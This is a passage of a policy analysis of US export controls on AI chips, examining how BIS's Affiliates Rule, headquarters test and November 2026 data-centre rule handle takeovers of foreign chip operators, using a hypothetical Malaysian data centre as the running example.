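BIS's software has been a separate problem. *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security*, a 2022 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reported that BIS analysts worked mainly with Google searches and Microsoft Excel, and that the large government databases they used to monitor trade crashed routinely. It estimated that fairly modest investments could make analysts five to ten times as productive. GAO's more recent audit found that information about licence applications was still spread across several classified and unclassified systems. In 2026 Congressman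 Crow proposed a law to replace BIS's main systems with a single one (*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33*).

Better software would help analysts track ownership because the evidence is scattered. A licence application might list one parent company, a Hong Kong stock-exchange filing another, and a visiting officer's notes a third. An analyst who must open each source separately will rarely notice the conflict. The office of Senator Jim Banks gives an example of a hidden connection that BIS missed. The Chinese firm Huawei obtained millions of chip components from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through another company, Sophgo. BIS learned of it only after a private firm that takes chips apart alerted TSMC.

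Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has argued that new enforcement agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). This is plausible, since BIS imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. But an agency that justifies its budget by its fines has a reason to pursue large companies with American assets, such as the software maker Cadence, which received a $95 million penalty. An investigation into who owns a Malaysian data centre could take just as long and produce no fine, particularly if the sale broke no rule.

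### What sellers stand to gain

A supplier makes its money when it delivers the chips. If Meranti Compute orders $240 million of chips and the seller's gross margin is 70 percent, a little below Nvidia's usual level, the seller earns about $168 million before overheads. A civil penalty for an unlawful sale can reach twice the value of the transaction, here $480 million, and individuals can go to prison. The supplier therefore has strong reasons to check the buyer before shipping. If a Chinese company lawfully buys Meranti Holdings two years later, the supplier has broken no rule and faces no penalty, however little attention it paid to the buyer after delivery.

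A supplier can even lose money by keeping track of a customer's ownership. It loses the next order if it discovers the new owner, and it can no longer service the chips if it finds a violation.

A supplier with another order from Meranti Compute has good reason to look at the owners again, because the headquarters test applies to every new shipment. That incentive is weakest when an operator has stopped buying, and such an operator may be the most attractive kind to take over quietly. The family also has an incentive to sell to a Chinese company that can't lawfully import H100s, since it may well pay more than a Japanese pension fund would for a business that already has 8,000 of them.

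Larger penalties make suppliers more careful about sales, but they cannot create a duty to monitor what happens after a sale. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* also notes that government-led training and outreach have slowed as penalties have risen. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, similarly describes BIS as engaging less with industry. Suppliers could use more guidance, especially on whether the sale of a company counts as a transfer of its chips.

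Making suppliers fully responsible for who later owns their customers would be hard. After delivery, a supplier normally has no right to see a customer's shareholder agreements or loan contracts, and it can't stop the customer's owners from selling. If it were held responsible for such a sale, it might deal only with very large companies such as Microsoft and Amazon and refuse smaller operators, most of which will never have a restricted owner. A narrower duty, such as reporting a change of owner that the supplier learns about, would avoid most of this difficulty.

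### What ample money would change

With ten times its present budget, BIS could buy the best ownership data, hire investigators who read Chinese, and send an officer to every company with controlled chips each year. It would probably discover many more takeovers, especially careless ones like Alpi's. Trained investigators with good data would also recognise more concealed owners on each visit, which made a large difference in the simple model of detection.

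More funding would help less with the closed registers. BIS could station more officers in Singapore and the Gulf to ask for information, but the local authorities would still decide whether to provide it. A nominee who keeps no written agreement with the real owner could deceive even a well-funded investigator.

Suppose one of the new investigators learns within a week that a Shenzhen company has bought Meranti Holdings. If the purchase needed no licence, BIS can refuse to license further chips or, if it has the necessary facts, put Meranti Compute on the Entity List. But it can't undo the purchase, and the 8,000 chips can keep running for as long as they last.

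Extra money would therefore have the least effect on the limits of the law and of American jurisdiction. It would also leave sellers' incentives much the same, because hiring more inspectors doesn't make a supplier liable for a lawful takeover. It would partly improve the poor ownership data and largely eliminate the shortage of staff and software.

A legal duty to report changes of control would cost BIS much less than visiting every holder each year. Honest companies would identify themselves, and a company that concealed a sale would be breaking a rule. BIS could then act against it when it found out. BIS would still need enough staff to read the reports and follow them up.

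## Does counting shareholdings close the gap?

Under BIS's Affiliates Rule, a foreign company faces the same restrictions as its owners if parties on certain lists own at least half of it. The rule was in force for six weeks in 2025 before BIS suspended it, and the suspension now runs until 10 January 2027. If the rule returns, it will stop some sales of new chips to companies that listed parties have bought. It won't affect the chips those companies already hold, and it won't apply if the new owner isn't on a list.

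### Which owners count

BIS announced the rule on 29 September 2025 and put it into effect the same day. Before then, a listed company could buy through a new subsidiary until BIS found the subsidiary and listed it too. According to the rule's text in the Federal Register (2025), BIS had spent substantial effort adding such companies one at a time. Kessler, the head of the agency, presented the rule as a way of "closing the loopholes" (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities*, 2025).

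The rule counts shares held by anyone on the Entity List or the Military End-User List, a BIS list of companies with ties to foreign armed forces. It also counts shares held by some parties under Treasury sanctions, including sanctions over Russia's invasion of Ukraine, terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. BIS left out its Unverified List, which names companies where officials couldn't complete an end-use check, because the reason they couldn't may have nothing to do with a company's subsidiaries.

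The rule can apply only to foreign companies. It would therefore not cover Aivres, the Californian subsidiary of Inspur that reportedly sold hardware to Megaspeed, even though Inspur is on the Entity List.

Restrictions also pass only from owners to the companies they own. Thompson Hine's *BIS Expands Entity List End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025) explains that a subsidiary's listing does not extend to its parent. Suppose a Chinese group has one listed subsidiary, which makes military drones. The Affiliates Rule would apply to Meranti Holdings if the drone maker bought it, but not if the group's unlisted parent did.

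An exporter that supplies a company covered by the rule is liable even if it didn't know who owned the company. Red Flag 29, which BIS added at the same time, applies when an exporter knows that its customer has a listed owner but doesn't know how large the stake is. The exporter must find out the percentage. If it can't, it must treat the customer as if the listed party owned at least half, which usually means applying for a licence. The application must name the listed owner and explain how the exporter tried to determine the size of the stake.

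This gives customers an incentive to hide listed investors. If Meranti Compute admits that it has one but can't document the stake, its supplier needs a licence, whereas Meranti may get its chips if it hides the investor altogether.

### The arithmetic

The Federal Register gives an example in which two listed companies, A and B, own 35 percent and 15 percent of Company C. Together they own 50 percent, so the rule covers C. C owns 50 percent of Company D, so the rule covers D too.

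Once listed owners hold half of C, BIS treats C as if it were listed and counts all of C's stake in D, instead of multiplying the stakes along the chain. Cleary Trade Watch, a law firm's trade publication, compares the method to a light switch. If listed owners held only 49 percent of C, BIS would count none of C's stake in D.

The table applies this method to Meranti Compute, where A and B are listed companies. An owner's economic share is the part of the profits it would receive if every company in the chain paid out all its earnings. Multiplying the stakes along the chain gives this share.

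| Who owns what | Does the rule apply to Meranti Compute? | Economic share of listed owners |
|---|---|---|
| A owns 50% of Meranti Holdings, which owns 50% of Meranti Compute | Yes | 25% |
| A owns 49% of Meranti Holdings, which owns all of Meranti Compute | No | 49% |
| A and B each own 25% of Meranti Holdings, which owns all of Meranti Compute | Yes | 50% |
| A owns 50% of Meranti Holdings, which owns 30% of Meranti Compute; A owns another 20% directly | Yes | 35% |
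| A owns 49% of Meranti Holdings, which owns 60% of Meranti Compute; A owns another 40% directly | No | 69% |

A listed company could bring another company under the rule with an economic share even smaller than 25 percent. If it held its share through a chain of five 50 percent stakes, it would have a claim to only about 3 percent of the profits of the last company in the chain.

The last row of the table is less certain than the others because the rule covers "indirect" ownership without defining it. BIS could argue that A's 29 percent through Meranti Holdings should be added to its direct 40 percent, though the Treasury doesn't count stakes that way under the rule that BIS copied.

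Adding stakes together can cover companies that no listed party controls. If two listed rivals each own 25 percent of a company and a family owns the other half, the family probably still runs it. The test can also miss a listed owner with 49 percent, even though that owner can usually choose the directors if hundreds of small investors hold the rest, because few of them will vote.

When a company has several listed owners, BIS applies the restrictions of the owner subject to the strictest set, no matter how small that owner's stake is. In Cleary Trade Watch's example, a party on the Military End-User List owns 45 percent of a company and a party on the Entity List owns 10 percent. Because their combined stake exceeds 50 percent, the company faces the Entity List restrictions, which can cover many more goods.

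The effect is greatest with an owner such as Huawei, whose listing extends American controls to some goods made abroad with American technology. If Huawei owns 1 percent of a company and other listed parties own 48 percent, the rule doesn't apply. If one of the others buys another 1 percent, the total reaches 50 percent and the company comes under Huawei's restrictions.

### The Treasury's version

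BIS took the 50 percent threshold from the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the Treasury that runs American financial sanctions. OFAC began adding up different owners' stakes only in August 2014, reversing its earlier guidance on the Russia sanctions, according to Crowell & Moring's *OFAC Changes Its Mind on Aggregate SDN Ownership*. BIS is stricter in one respect, because OFAC generally combines stakes only if the owners are under the same type of sanctions.

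The Treasury's rule has much more effect after a takeover. OFAC's strongest sanctions freeze a party's property and forbid Americans to deal with that party. If a party under those sanctions bought half of Meranti Holdings, American engineers, software companies and banks would have to stop serving Meranti Compute, even if it never ordered another chip. An American bank holding Meranti's money would have to freeze it and report it to the Treasury, so the government might also learn of the takeover.

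The chips would still be in Malaysia, held by a Malaysian company, and the Treasury could not switch them off. But a data centre that can't easily pay or receive dollars is much less useful to its new owner.

The Affiliates Rule has no such effect on the day of a takeover. According to the Federal Register, the EAR are "not focused on property", and the rule requires a licence only when a company it covers is a party to an export, reexport or transfer. Most Chinese companies on the Entity List, including Huawei, are not under the Treasury's freezing sanctions, so the Treasury's rule doesn't apply when they take over another company.

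### What happens on the day a stake crosses the line

Suppose the Affiliates Rule is back in force and a listed Turkish company owns 49 percent of Meranti Holdings. (If the company were Chinese, the headquarters test might apply too.) On 1 March 2027, the Turkish company buys another 1 percent.

From that day, suppliers need a licence to send Meranti Compute anything they would need a licence to send the Turkish company, which in most cases includes even fans and power cables. New AI chips for Malaysia already need a licence, but BIS would now usually refuse it. A distributor that checked Meranti's owners in February and shipped in March without checking again could be liable.

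Meranti Compute can keep running the 8,000 chips it already has. It doesn't have to return them, report them or tell BIS that a listed company now owns half of its parent. On the better reading of the EAR, buying shares isn't itself a transfer, and the rule doesn't make it one.

A company can stop being covered by the rule just as quickly. If the Turkish company sells the 1 percent to an unlisted buyer on 1 April, the rule stops applying that day, without any application to BIS. Removal is much harder for a company that BIS has listed by name, because a committee of government departments must vote for it unanimously.

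The owner can also fall below 50 percent without selling any shares. If Meranti Holdings has 100 shares and the Turkish company owns 50, issuing one new share to a friendly investor reduces its stake to 49.5 percent. The large minority stake would still be a red flag, so suppliers should check that their goods won't end up with the listed owner. But if they find no sign of that, Meranti's ownership no longer requires them to get a licence.

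When the rule began, BIS allowed goods already on their way on 29 September 2025 to be delivered until 29 October. The rule makes no such allowance for a customer that crosses the ownership threshold later, so a supplier has good reason to require customers to warn it before they sell shares.

### What the rule did in six weeks

WireScreen, a company that maps the ownership of Chinese businesses, estimated that the rule would raise the number of restricted Chinese companies from about 1,300 to about 20,000. BIS expected the rule to add only 245 licence applications a year, less than 1 percent of its usual workload.

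Both figures could be right. Many of the 20,000 companies may buy nothing from America, and suppliers may drop a customer rather than apply for a licence that BIS will probably refuse. Neither figure shows how many of these companies hold AI chips.

The rule was also slow to take effect outside China. A temporary licence allowed exports to these newly restricted companies in certain countries, mostly American allies, until about the end of November. It also covered some joint ventures with American and allied companies elsewhere. According to Egan, Fisch and colleagues in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, the rule lasted only until 10 November, before the licence was due to expire.

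The best-known company to come under the rule was Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. Its owner, the Chinese company Wingtech, had been on the Entity List since December 2024. Nexperia was not listed, but the rule extended Wingtech's restrictions to it.

On 30 September 2025, one day after the rule took effect, the Dutch government used a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods to give itself power to block decisions at Nexperia. In early October an Amsterdam court suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech founder Zhang Xuezheng, and put nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under independent management. China then barred Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting, and carmakers in several countries warned of shortages. The Dutch government suspended its order in November, but that did not reverse the court's measures.

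Not all of this can be attributed to the Affiliates Rule. The Dutch government gave poor management and the possible loss of technology as its reasons, and the minister responsible denied acting under American pressure. The shortages came from the Dutch and Chinese measures rather than from American licences. Still, court documents show that American officials told the Dutch in June that Nexperia's chief executive would almost certainly have to be replaced for the company to get an exemption from the coming restrictions.

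That advice fits poorly with a test that counts only shares. Replacing Zhang would not have changed Wingtech's percentage, and neither did the court's decision to let somebody else vote the shares. BIS can exempt a company from the rule if it sees little risk that goods will reach the listed owner, and it was apparently going to consider who ran Nexperia when deciding whether to do so. Control could therefore affect exemptions, even though only shareholdings determine which companies the rule restricts.

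In October 2025, BIS added the Chinese trading subsidiary of Arrow Electronics, an American distributor of electronic parts, to the Entity List by name, in an action over American parts found in drones. Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年* (2025) reports that BIS removed the subsidiary and six aliases connected with Arrow on 10 November, the day it suspended the Affiliates Rule. The removal did not depend on the suspension, because these names were on the list itself.

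The six aliases had been listed under Arrow Electronics (Hong Kong), which Caixin describes as unrelated to the American group and which stayed on the list. BIS appears to have confused two groups with nearly the same name. Such errors matter more when a listing automatically covers subsidiaries, because a mistake about one company then also applies to every foreign company in which it owns half the shares.

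### Selling a business to escape a listing

Huawei's sale of its Honor phone business is an example of a company leaving an owner on the Entity List. BIS listed Huawei in May 2019 and tightened its restrictions in 2020. Huawei then struggled to get chips for its phones. In November 2020 it sold Honor to a new company, Shenzhen Zhixin, whose backers included more than 30 Honor dealers and distributors and a business owned by the city of Shenzhen. Huawei said it would keep no shares in Honor and have no part in running it.

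By January 2021 Honor had announced agreements with Qualcomm, Intel and other suppliers. It had largely the same staff and products as before, but its owner was no longer on the list. In August 2021 a group of Republicans in Congress asked the Commerce Department to list Honor itself, arguing that the sale was a way around the controls. Government departments reportedly disagreed, and BIS did not list Honor at the time.

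The Affiliates Rule would not have changed much. If it had existed in 2020, it would have applied to any Honor company in which Huawei owned at least half the shares, and it would have stopped applying when the sale closed. In some ways BIS should want that result, because Huawei lost a large phone business. If restrictions still applied to a company after a real sale, an owner on the Entity List would have little reason to sell it.

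It is hard to tell a real sale from a staged one. A listed owner could sell Meranti Holdings to a friend, lend the friend the money and keep a long contract for all the computing power. The new shareholder's name wouldn't reveal any of this. A supplier would have to ask where the money came from and what contracts remained. Megaspeed's sale to Swiftdata raises the same questions.

### From a one-year pause to January 2027

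BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of a trade agreement with China. In April 2025, China had begun to restrict exports of certain rare earths, metals used in magnets and many electronic products. It greatly widened those restrictions in October, ten days after BIS issued the Affiliates Rule. The new Chinese rules also included a 50 percent test, under which China would normally refuse exports to subsidiaries of foreign companies on its control lists.

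On 30 October 2025 the United States announced that it would pause the Affiliates Rule for a year, and China agreed to suspend its October measures for the same period. *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) put the pause into effect on 10 November and provided for the rule to return automatically a year later unless the bureau acted again.

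The suspension applied to listed owners from every country, including Russia, even though BIS had agreed to it in talks with China. This arguably conceded more than the agreement required. The Treasury's 50 percent rule still applied to parties under Treasury sanctions.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed the rule's return until January 2027. China extended its side of the agreement for the same two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Its suspension covers industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology as well as rare earths, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026), and the two governments were still negotiating a broader trade deal.

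The extensions came before an expected meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026). China also kept its export controls on 16 American organisations suspended, according to *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The Affiliates Rule is now one item in a large package, so its return may depend more on the state of the trade talks than on how well it works.

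BIS has not yet addressed public criticism of the rule either. Both suspension notices state that it did not consider the 29 comments it received but will do so in future rulemaking.

### Objections and replies

Exporters complain mainly about the cost of finding out who owns their customers. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) expected many more companies to need screening software with ownership data, which mainly large international companies had bought before. It also pointed out that no such software has complete data, and it doubted that full compliance would be possible if BIS penalised exporters who used good software and still missed a listed owner.

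BIS replies that exporters should already be tracing ownership to comply with the Treasury's rule. That's a fair answer for a bank or a multinational company, but it's less convincing for a small exporter that sells parts to China. Most of the Chinese companies on the Entity List are not under Treasury sanctions, so the exporter may never have needed to trace their subsidiaries.

An exporter who can't determine the ownership can apply for a licence and let BIS investigate. If BIS finds that listed parties own less than half, it returns the application and the sale can go ahead. But ArentFox Schiff ask what BIS will do if it can't determine the percentage either, and how much research it expects from an exporter who has no reason to suspect a customer. BIS could answer both questions without changing the rule.

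The cost objection is weak for large orders of AI chips, where the price easily covers a thorough investigation. BIS could apply the rule only to advanced chips and other sensitive goods, which would relieve most exporters. But subsidiaries of listed military suppliers could then keep buying ordinary electronic parts, some of which end up in weapons.

A more serious problem for AI chips is that a listed buyer can stop at 49 percent. BIS responds that a large minority stake is a red flag and that it can still list the partly owned company by name. Both depend on somebody noticing the stake and deciding to act, so they lack the percentage rule's advantage of applying automatically.

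BIS asked for comments on whether the ownership threshold should be lower. A 25 percent threshold would catch the 49 percent owner, but a buyer could then take a 24 percent stake instead. It would also cover many more companies that listed parties don't control. If a listed company owned 25 percent of one company, which owned 25 percent of another, the rule would cover the last company even though the listed company's economic share of it was only about 6 percent. Even so, a lower threshold may be worthwhile for AI chips, because few companies buy them in large numbers and a mistaken refusal affects fewer people.

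Any percentage threshold misses control that doesn't depend on shares. Under BIS's guidance, as Thompson Hine reports it, the rule doesn't cover a company that a listed party controls if that party owns less than half of it. A lender with a veto or a customer that has paid for the whole building might have control without owning any shares. Signs of such control are red flags, but they matter only if the exporter has some reason to know about them.

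BIS could extend the rule to anyone who has the power to direct a company. That would fit the rule's purpose better, but exporters would then have to judge who controls whom, which they would find hard to accept under a rule that makes them liable for honest mistakes. It would be more reasonable for BIS to decide the difficult cases itself before the sale, as it can when the exporter needs a licence anyway.

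The remaining objection to the Affiliates Rule is that it provokes retaliation. China's October measures threatened manufacturers far outside the chip industry, and their timing and 50 percent test suggest they were partly a response to the rule. But China had already restricted rare earths in April, so it evidently didn't need the rule as a reason. The United States may also have benefited from having a rule to trade away.

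Repeated suspensions can discourage exporters from preparing for the rule. An exporter that bought ownership data in October 2025 had less need of it in November, and one that expects another extension in January 2027 may not prepare at all. While the rule is suspended, BIS can still list subsidiaries individually, as International Trade Insights noted when the suspension began. It listed Megaspeed's subsidiaries in November 2026, but only after the group had reportedly imported billions of dollars' worth of chips.

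The Affiliates Rule probably wouldn't have stopped those imports. None of the companies known to have owned Megaspeed in 2023 seems to have been on a BIS list then, so the rule would have had no listed owner's shares to count. Now that BIS has listed Swiftdata, the rule would automatically cover any new foreign company in which Swiftdata owned half the shares. It would not cover a company that Tan Yong Pong, who isn't listed, formed in his own name. A buyer with $240 million to spend on chips can easily afford to set up a new, unlisted company.

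## Does asking where the ultimate parent is based close the gap?

The headquarters test depends on where a company's ultimate parent is based, not on a list of names or an ownership percentage, so a parent based in China can't avoid it by setting up a new, unlisted buyer. But like the Affiliates Rule, it applies only when somebody exports, reexports or transfers a chip, so it probably wouldn't affect Meranti Compute's 8,000 installed chips if a Shenzhen company bought Meranti Holdings.

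The rule BIS issued in November 2026 goes further, because it also covers what a data centre does with its chips years after delivery. It deals better with a change in who owns the data centre's customers than with a change in who owns the data centre itself.

### How the test works

BIS's first controls on AI chips, in October 2022, covered shipments to China, so a Chinese group could still order the same chips for a subsidiary in Malaysia. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced the headquarters test, which removed that option from 17 November 2023.

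If a customer's ultimate parent is based in Shenzhen, the supplier now needs a licence even though the chips are going to Johor and the companies in between are in Singapore and the British Virgin Islands.

According to BIS, the test originally covered chips in entries 3A090.a and 3A090.b, computers containing them, and related products in other entries. 3A090.a is for the most powerful chips, including the H100, and 3A090.b is for weaker ones.

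A company that fails the test can still apply for a licence, but its chances are poor. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect in January, introduced case-by-case review for exports to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's H200, a close relative of the H100. It kept a presumption of denial for companies outside China with a parent in Country Group D:5. A Shenzhen company could therefore have a better chance of getting H200s for use in Shenzhen than for a subsidiary in Malaysia, which is odd if BIS is mainly worried about who uses the computing power.

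### What counts as a headquarters?

BIS uses the terms "headquartered" and "ultimate parent company" throughout its May 2026 guidance and in its introduction to the November rule, but doesn't define them in either place. Exporters have to rely on the ordinary meaning of the words.

A company can be registered in one place and have its headquarters in another. Alibaba's parent company is registered in the Cayman Islands but run from Hangzhou. A test based on registration would treat much of China's technology industry as based in the Caribbean. To define a headquarters, BIS could sensibly start with *Hertz v. Friend* (2010), a case about which courts can hear a lawsuit, though the decision doesn't bind BIS when it interprets the EAR. The US Supreme Court held that a company's principal place of business is its "nerve center", where its senior officers direct and coordinate its activities.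 An office used only for board meetings doesn't qualify.

The table applies the ordinary meaning of the words to several possible new owners of Meranti Compute.

| Event | Ultimate parent afterwards | Does the headquarters test apply to new chips? |
|---|---|---|
| A Shenzhen company buys Meranti Holdings | The Shenzhen company | Yes |
| A Cayman Islands company run from Beijing buys Meranti Holdings | The Cayman company | Almost certainly |
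| A Chinese citizen living in Singapore buys Meranti Holdings and runs it there | Meranti Holdings | No |
| An investor living in Shanghai buys Meranti Holdings and runs it from Shanghai | Meranti Holdings | Arguably |
| A Shenzhen company and a Japanese company each buy half of Meranti Holdings | Unclear | Unclear |
| A Chinese customer finances the data centre and gets a veto over other customers | Meranti Holdings | No |

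The test depends on where a company is based, not on its founder's nationality. This is fair to the many Chinese citizens who own ordinary businesses abroad, and BIS would have trouble justifying a rule that treated them all as suspects. If the owner of a Singapore holding company lives in China, BIS could argue that the company's real headquarters are wherever the owner makes decisions, but a supplier would rarely have the evidence to judge.

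A company can also move its headquarters, as the AI start-up Manus did in 2025 when it moved from China to Singapore. The test is written in the present tense, so a company that has really moved should pass it, even if its founders and most of its engineers are Chinese, but one that rents an office in Singapore while its executives stay in Beijing should fail. Most real moves fall between these two cases, and BIS has not said whether it gives more weight to the location of the chief executive, the board or most of the staff.

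A subsidiary can lose its Chinese parent without any company relocating. When new investors reduced GDS's stake in DayOne to about 36 percent, DayOne arguably no longer had a parent company, although GDS remained a large shareholder. Suppliers could reasonably disagree about whether a 36 percent stake makes GDS the parent if the other shares are widely spread.

### The year of doubt

In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere. The rule moved the headquarters test for ".a" chips from section 744.23 of the EAR to section 742.6, where it became part of the new worldwide requirement. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It did not make clear whether the headquarters test was still in force.

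The test for the weaker ".b" chips had stayed in section 744.23, so the doubt affected only the most powerful chips.

BIS answered the question about a year later, in its guidance of 31 May 2026. It explained that its non-enforcement policy applied to the new destination-based requirements, and that the older headquarters-based requirement had continued throughout. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) likewise describes the headquarters-based requirement as "fully in force" despite the May 2025 announcement, and Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advises exporters to keep applying for licences unless an exception is available.

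Many servers have encryption features, so exporters classify them under an encryption entry instead of 4A090, with the suffix ".z" if they contain advanced chips. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), updated on 17 June, confirmed that the guidance covers these ".z" servers too. Without that answer, a supplier might have thought that an H100 needed a licence on its own but not inside one of these servers.

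Nobody appears to have counted the chips that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries bought during the year of doubt. The only public figure is still a guess of hundreds of thousands, from an unnamed source cited by the South China Morning Post. At $30,000 each, 200,000 chips would cost $6 billion.

Whether those sales broke the law depends on how one reads the May 2025 announcement. BIS says it declined to enforce only the AI Diffusion Rule's "new" compliance requirements, and the headquarters test was already 18 months old. A supplier could reply that the test for ".a" chips by then existed only in text from the AI Diffusion Rule, and that an agency can't fairly punish people for misreading a policy it took a year to explain. BIS seems to have considered violations possible, because the guidance refers readers to its voluntary self-disclosure procedure, under which companies report their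 own breaches in the hope of a smaller penalty.

The guidance did, however, allow bona fide operators to keep using the chips they already had until further notice. If a Chinese group's Malaysian subsidiary had bought 5,000 H100s in autumn 2025, it could keep running all of them but would need a licence to buy another. The guidance didn't define "bona fide" or specify whether an operator would keep this protection after a change of owner.

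### What the November 2026 rule added

BIS released its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The rule added section 744.24 to the EAR. This section requires a licence for chips in any data centre outside the United States that provides a significant volume of computing power to customers who fail the headquarters test. BIS reviews licence applications case by case. A data centre in Texas can buy chips without an export, so section 744.24 doesn't restrict whom it serves.

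BIS's control also covers American chips built into foreign-made equipment, such as a Taiwanese server. Under the EAR's *de minimis* provisions, a foreign product with only a small share of American content can fall outside the regulations, but Morrison Foerster explain that this exemption isn't available here.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of about 15,832. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, an earlier publication by the law firm Perkins Coie, gives a nearly identical figure, equating 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end AI chips, or 15,800 each.

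An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the threshold. That many would cost about $23 million and draw roughly one megawatt of power. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 are enough. Meranti Compute's 8,000 H100s have a combined TPP of about 127 million, so it could lease 9 percent of them to Chinese customers without a licence, but not 10 percent.

The economist Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, considers the threshold so low that it covers almost any AI data centre. It is low for a modern data centre, but a customer can still do a lot of computing below it. TPP measures speed regardless of how long the chips run, so a customer could rent 757 H100s all year. At 40 percent of their top speed for 16-bit arithmetic, they would perform nearly 10^25 operations. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose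 AI model poses systemic risks if its training used more than 10^25 operations. A year's use of those chips would be enough to train a capable model, though the most advanced ones need much more computing.

An operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work between two connected data centres, because BIS adds up the computing power across "linked" centres. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two linked sites that each rent 400 H100s to Chinese customers are below the threshold separately but above it together, at about 12.7 million TPP.

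A Chinese company could still rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators. It would have trouble training one large model that way, since the chips need to exchange data constantly and a network between the sites might count as linking them. But it could run copies of a finished model at all ten, because the copies don't need to communicate.

The provision on starting to serve Chinese customers above the threshold after delivery matters most for installed chips, because it covers even those that needed no licence when they arrived. The owner, the operator or another party making the transfer must get the licence.

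**Existing services.** A data centre that was already providing this much computing power to Chinese customers before the rule must obtain a licence within 90 days (by 17 February 2027) to continue. Otherwise it will "face future export restrictions". The EAR give BIS up to 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, so even an operator that applied on the first day might be waiting at the deadline. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the 90 days were for companies with pending chip sales, but BIS's text gives them to data centres with existing customers. Some shipments already on their way get a separate 30-day period.

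The new licence requirement for Malaysia also applies to Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in all five. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The exclusion for American-based groups applies only if the sender reports the transaction to BIS.

The rule also limits how foundries and packaging firms can show that a customer's chip design falls outside the strictest controls. These limits depend partly on where the chip designer's ultimate parent is based, so a takeover can affect a designer's ability to have new chips made. The limits don't affect a data centre that already has its chips.

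### Does a new owner trigger any of this?

Suppose again that a Shenzhen company buys Meranti Holdings in December 2026, and that Meranti Compute keeps serving the same Malaysian customers with the same 8,000 chips.

| Provision | Does the new owner alone trigger it? | What would trigger it at Meranti Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters test | Not for installed chips | A new delivery, or a transfer of chips to the new owner |
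| Data-centre control on new chips | No | An order for chips that the supplier knows will serve Chinese customers above the threshold |
| Control on later changes of use | Probably not | Giving the new owner more than 757 H100s' worth of computing power |
| Linked data centres | No | Networking Meranti's site with another of the owner's sites, if together they serve Chinese customers above the threshold |
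| 90-day period | No | Large Chinese customers that Meranti already had before the rule |
| Licence requirement for Malaysia | No | Any new advanced chip, whoever owns Meranti, unless its group is based in the United States |

The "probably not" in the third row depends on what Meranti Compute does with its own chips. After the sale, Meranti is itself a company with an ultimate parent in China. If it rents out all its chips to unrelated Malaysian firms, it provides no computing power to a Chinese group. But if it uses 1,000 of the chips to train its own models, the data centre provides about 15.8 million TPP to a company with a Chinese parent. By BIS's description of the rule, that could require a licence from the day of the takeover, even though Meranti is still running the same programs.

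The rule applies more naturally to a takeover of a customer. Suppose a Shenzhen group buys a Malaysian software company that rents 1,000 of Meranti's chips. Meranti has changed nothing, but it now supplies a company whose ultimate parent is in China. This seems to fit BIS's summary, which covers a data centre that "starts providing" significant computing power to such companies. An opponent could object that the same customer running the same programs is not a new end user or a new end use, so there is no transfer to license. That argument is serious, but it would let Chinese groups avoid the control by buying existing customers, which BIS surely didn't intend.

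BIS therefore has a reasonable case for requiring a new licence when a large customer gets a new owner, but a much weaker one when the data centre does. Chip exporters must look into who owns the data centres they supply, and data centres must look into who owns their customers, but neither duty requires a data centre to report its own new owner.

The American exclusion creates a different problem, because a company can qualify for it at delivery and lose it later. Suppose an American company buys Meranti Holdings, and Meranti Compute then orders 10,000 more chips without a licence. A year later, the American company sells Meranti to a family in Singapore. The family now controls chips that Meranti would have needed a licence to buy under the family's ownership, and BIS never had a chance to assess them. If the parties had planned this from the start, BIS could accuse them of evading the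 regulations. But American companies sell foreign subsidiaries for many ordinary reasons, and a plan would be hard to prove.

BIS would at least know from the sender's report where the 10,000 chips first went. It could use these reports to decide which companies to watch in case they are sold.

The licence requirement for Malaysia also gives BIS more information about operators that keep growing. Each time Meranti Compute orders more chips, BIS receives an application and can ask who owns the company. BIS will ask often if an operator replaces or adds chips every year, but it won't ask if the operator stops buying after a takeover.

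### The case for the rule

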